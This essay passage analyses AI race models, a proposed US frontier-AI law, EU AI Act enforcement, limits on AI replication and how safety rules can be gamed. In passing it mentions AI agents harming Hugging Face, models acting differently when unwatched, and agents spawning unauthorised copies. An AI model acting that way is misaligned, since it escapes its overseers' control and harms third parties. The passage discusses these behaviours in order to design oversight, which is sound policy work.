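In the earlier version of the model, unsafe developers were 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, and unsafe development spread against the developers' common interest when the risk of a setback was between 33% and 78%. The table shows how two kinds of sanctions change average payoffs in a population that is half safe and half unsafe. A payoff of 1 represents winning the full prize at the safe speed. The one-sided sanction in the last row slows the safe developer by a tenth.

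| Risk of a setback | Sanctions | Safe developer | Unsafe developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | None | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 60% | Stop both developers | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 20% | None | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| 20% | Stop only the unsafe developer | 0.70 | 0.30 |

At 60% risk, a sanction that halts the whole race is enough to make safe development spread. The safe developer gains nothing from it directly, but unsafe developers lose the easy wins against safe rivals that made them successful. Han and colleagues show that such a sanction works throughout the range where private and common interests conflict.

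At 20% risk, the developers would earn 0.60 each if all were unsafe and 0.50 each if all were safe. A one-sided sanction that places little burden on the punisher still makes safe development spread, because the punisher wins every race against an unsafe rival. In the model, this counts as over-regulation, meaning that sanctions suppress innovation that was worth its risk to the developers. If a setback also hurt the public, the same sanction might be justified.

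In the model, rewards avoid over-regulation because they let safe developers help one another go faster instead of slowing anyone down. But safe developers also have an incentive to accept help without giving any, because helping others uses their own resources.

Another way to avoid over-regulation is to punish only developers that break a voluntary commitment. In the model described in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), such sanctions greatly reduced unsafe behaviour where it was harmful, without hindering beneficial innovation. A real company can avoid the penalty by making no commitment, so customers, investors or recruits would have to give it a reason to make one.

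*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) points out that most race models assume the winner takes everything. It recommends research on alternatives, including safety tests that laboratories share and the Windfall Clause, a proposal for companies to distribute extraordinary AI profits more widely. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, sharing the prize reduces the risk. When two teams know neither their own skill nor each other's, a winner-takes-all prize leads to a 50% chance of disaster. If the winner gives the loser a fifth of the prize, a rival's success becomes worth a quarter as much as one's own, and the chance falls to 33%. If the winner gives away a third, both teams choose full safety.

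The effect is much weaker if each team knows its own skill. In that case, giving away a third of the money lowers the chance of disaster only from 67% to 56%. Sharing money also doesn't reduce the incentive to win for a laboratory that wants prestige or a military advantage for its country.

### The legislative outline of November 2026

The models leave open who would impose a sanction and how that person would detect unsafe work. Amodei's second essay on pacing offers an outline of a US law that would settle both. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, summarises the five elements:

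- **Risk assessments.** Companies would assess the risks each time they begin to train a frontier model or deploy one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- **Outside testing.** Government agencies or organisations they license would test models for risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a release, or even internal training and use, through a defined administrative process.
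- **Embedded evaluators.** Independent evaluators would have roughly the same access as employees.
- **A waiting period.** A company could not immediately use a much more capable model to improve future models. The wait would start at perhaps 60 to 90 days.
- **Pacing.** The law would moderate the speed of progress across the industry.

Amodei argues that self-regulation can't be a complete solution because the "defection of one company" is enough to endanger the public. A law that binds every company would also remove the penalty for being the only careful one. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei adds that federal rules should mostly set a minimum that states could exceed, and that compliance should not protect a company from liability for harm.

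Lifland supports the first three elements and the power to block models. He expects the decisions to be contested, because nobody can yet assess the risks precisely, but he still prefers a government's judgement to the companies'. According to the AI Futures Project's model, a 60–90 day wait starting in January 2027 would delay AI able to do the work of the best human AI researchers by about two months, and AI able to automate nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. These estimates are very uncertain and assume the wait applies to every small improvement.

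That assumption matters because Amodei's wording covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities". If the threshold were a 10% improvement, a company could make four improvements of 5% each and end up 22% ahead without having to wait. A regulator could close this gap by measuring each model against the last one that completed a waiting period, instead of against its immediate predecessor.

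The effect of a testing requirement also depends on the tester's staff and equipment. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a different framework, which would require an evaluation by CAISI, a US government centre for testing AI, before release. CAISI could not block a model, whereas Amodei's outline would at least give the government that power. Developers could also release a model if CAISI missed the deadline for evaluating it. If they submitted 15 models in a period when CAISI could finish ten evaluations, five could be released unexamined.

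*Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) distinguishes three ways to slow AI down: limits on inputs such as computing power, safety standards that a model must meet before work continues, and limits on how much progress a company may make at a time. Input limits are easy to measure and agree on, but Leicht thinks companies could game them fairly easily, for example by recording research experiments as work for customers. He recommends preparing all three and combining them in sequence. If nobody has worked out a method beforehand, he expects alarmed politicians to choose a blunt one, such as closing a laboratory or banning new models.

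Any of these laws would first have to pass. The Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January and have promised to make AI a priority, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs, told Stanton that he expected the Trump administration to veto regulation. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy, thought some Republicans might now cooperate.

### China and the limits of national rules

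Lifland's main objection is that a national slowdown can't last the many years he thinks are necessary, because America's lead over China is much shorter than that. If American laboratories are six months ahead and a law halves their speed, Chinese laboratories continuing at full speed would catch up in a year, and after that the law would hold back only the companies that obey it.

Amodei wants to lengthen the lead by stopping chip shipments to China, blocking remote access to data centres and protecting models from theft. He also supports safety talks with China. Lifland instead wants America to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume development only if China were determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

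The disagreement is partly about how long safety research will take. A well-protected lead might allow enough time if the research takes a year or two, but no plausible export control would preserve a lead for ten years. In that case, competition between countries would undo what the law had achieved among companies. Amodei rejects a complete halt as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

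### What the European Union can already do

The European Union can act under existing law. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, the category that includes large language models. It can demand information, evaluate a model, require a company to reduce serious risks, and restrict a model's availability in the EU or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

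A fine of 3% of annual turnover equals 11 days of revenue. A company that expected breaking a rule to give it a lead of several months might accept the fine. Losing access to European customers would usually be a much stronger deterrent, and it is harder to budget for.

These powers apply to foreign companies that want to sell in Europe, wherever their laboratories are. Their weak point is that the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. AI agents can cause harm at that stage, as OpenAI's did in the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei's outline is stricter here because it covers internal training and use. If the United States adopted something like it, the two approaches would complement each other.

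### Controlling how AI systems multiply

Restrictions on copying matter most for AI systems themselves. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller and colleagues call for central control of AI replication, so that people keep deciding which systems multiply. A company that runs its models only on its own computers already has this control, because it can count the copies, approve changes and switch copies off.

Central control is much harder for models that anyone can download, because copying one means copying a file, and nobody can recall the files that people already have. A regulator could instead control the large data centres needed to run many copies at once, or require their operators to check which agents may start new copies. These measures would not cover small copies on private machines.

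Centralisation would also remove the protection that Boudry sees in having many people do the breeding, because a single authority with one approval test could push all AI systems towards the same dangerous trait. Whoever controls copying still needs a good rule for choosing what to copy. In the simulated market, for example, the rule selected for wrong answers.

Rana and Singh ask for measurable thresholds, which would let a regulator supervise only the deployments with the capacity to evolve instead of every chatbot. Based on Lewontin's conditions, the regulator could check whether an agent can start copies without approval, whether changes in one copy pass to the next, and whether the number of copies depends on those changes.

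For the first of these, a regulator could borrow a number from epidemiology, the average number of new copies each unauthorised copy makes before someone removes it. If the average is 1.2, then 100 copies will become about 620 after ten generations, and if it is 0.8, about 11 will remain. The regulator could therefore aim to keep it well below 1. But it would have to estimate the average from the copies it can find, and those it can't find may multiply fastest.

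Amodei wants to crack down on distillation, training a model on another model's outputs, because it lets trailing laboratories catch up cheaply. A more secure lead could give a careful company time for safety work. But followers can also copy safety methods, and his "race to the top" depends on their doing so. A leader would have to keep its models secret while publishing its safety methods.

### When pressure moves to what nobody measures

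Selection continues under a new rule, which changes what laboratories, models and researchers are rewarded for. They can adapt to it as they did to the old one. Smaldino and colleagues fear that researchers will adopt "the veneer of open science" without becoming more rigorous. A group could publish its data in an unusable form or preregister a vague plan. If funders reward the open-science label, such groups will become more common, even if nobody in them means to deceive.

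A safety law can likewise improve the trait it measures while making another worse. Suppose a laboratory has twelve weeks for checks before a release, and spends six on misuse and six on whether the model behaves differently when its inputs suggest that nobody is watching. A law then requires ten weeks of evidence on misuse. If competition prevents the laboratory from delaying the release, only two weeks remain for hidden behaviour. Legislators could have prevented this by requiring more total time or by letting the evaluators decide where to look.

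The people who write and enforce rules also face competition. Conferences compete for submissions, and a leaderboard needs the best-known models to attract visitors. Singh and colleagues suggest that some of Chatbot Arena's problems came from a series of concessions to large companies. Governments want investment and fear falling behind other countries. Companies that propose rules have a stake in the result, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Amodei's earlier proposals would draw accusations that he was trying to lock in Anthropic's dominance. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that regulation can change what the market rewards, but objects to letting a company that is winning the race design it.

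Some designs lessen these problems. A lottery among applicants who meet a minimum standard doesn't reward them for going far above it, so they have less reason to push a measure to extremes than they would under a ranking. Applicants just below the standard still have a reason to exaggerate, because a small exaggeration can qualify them. Random audits and unannounced tests make it harder to prepare for a particular measure. Evaluators embedded in a company can look for problems that no test covers, provided that someone other than the company pays them and, as Karpf argues about bank supervisors, the government can punish what they find.

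Using several rules at once helps if they miss different problems. A researcher who can't satisfy both a novelty panel and a benchmark with the same trick has more reason to do good work. But if all the rules depend on the same easily checked signal, adding more changes little. Rules also need regular revision, which a law can allow by stating its aim and letting an agency update the tests.

Liability has an advantage over all tests. It depends on the harm and on whether the company took reasonable care, so a company can't escape it by moving the danger to a trait that no test covers. But courts act after the harm, the victims must be able to trace it to the company, and the company must be able to pay. If a disaster were large enough to bankrupt the company, most of the damages would go unpaid, so the company would have too little reason to prevent it unless a regulator could intervene first.
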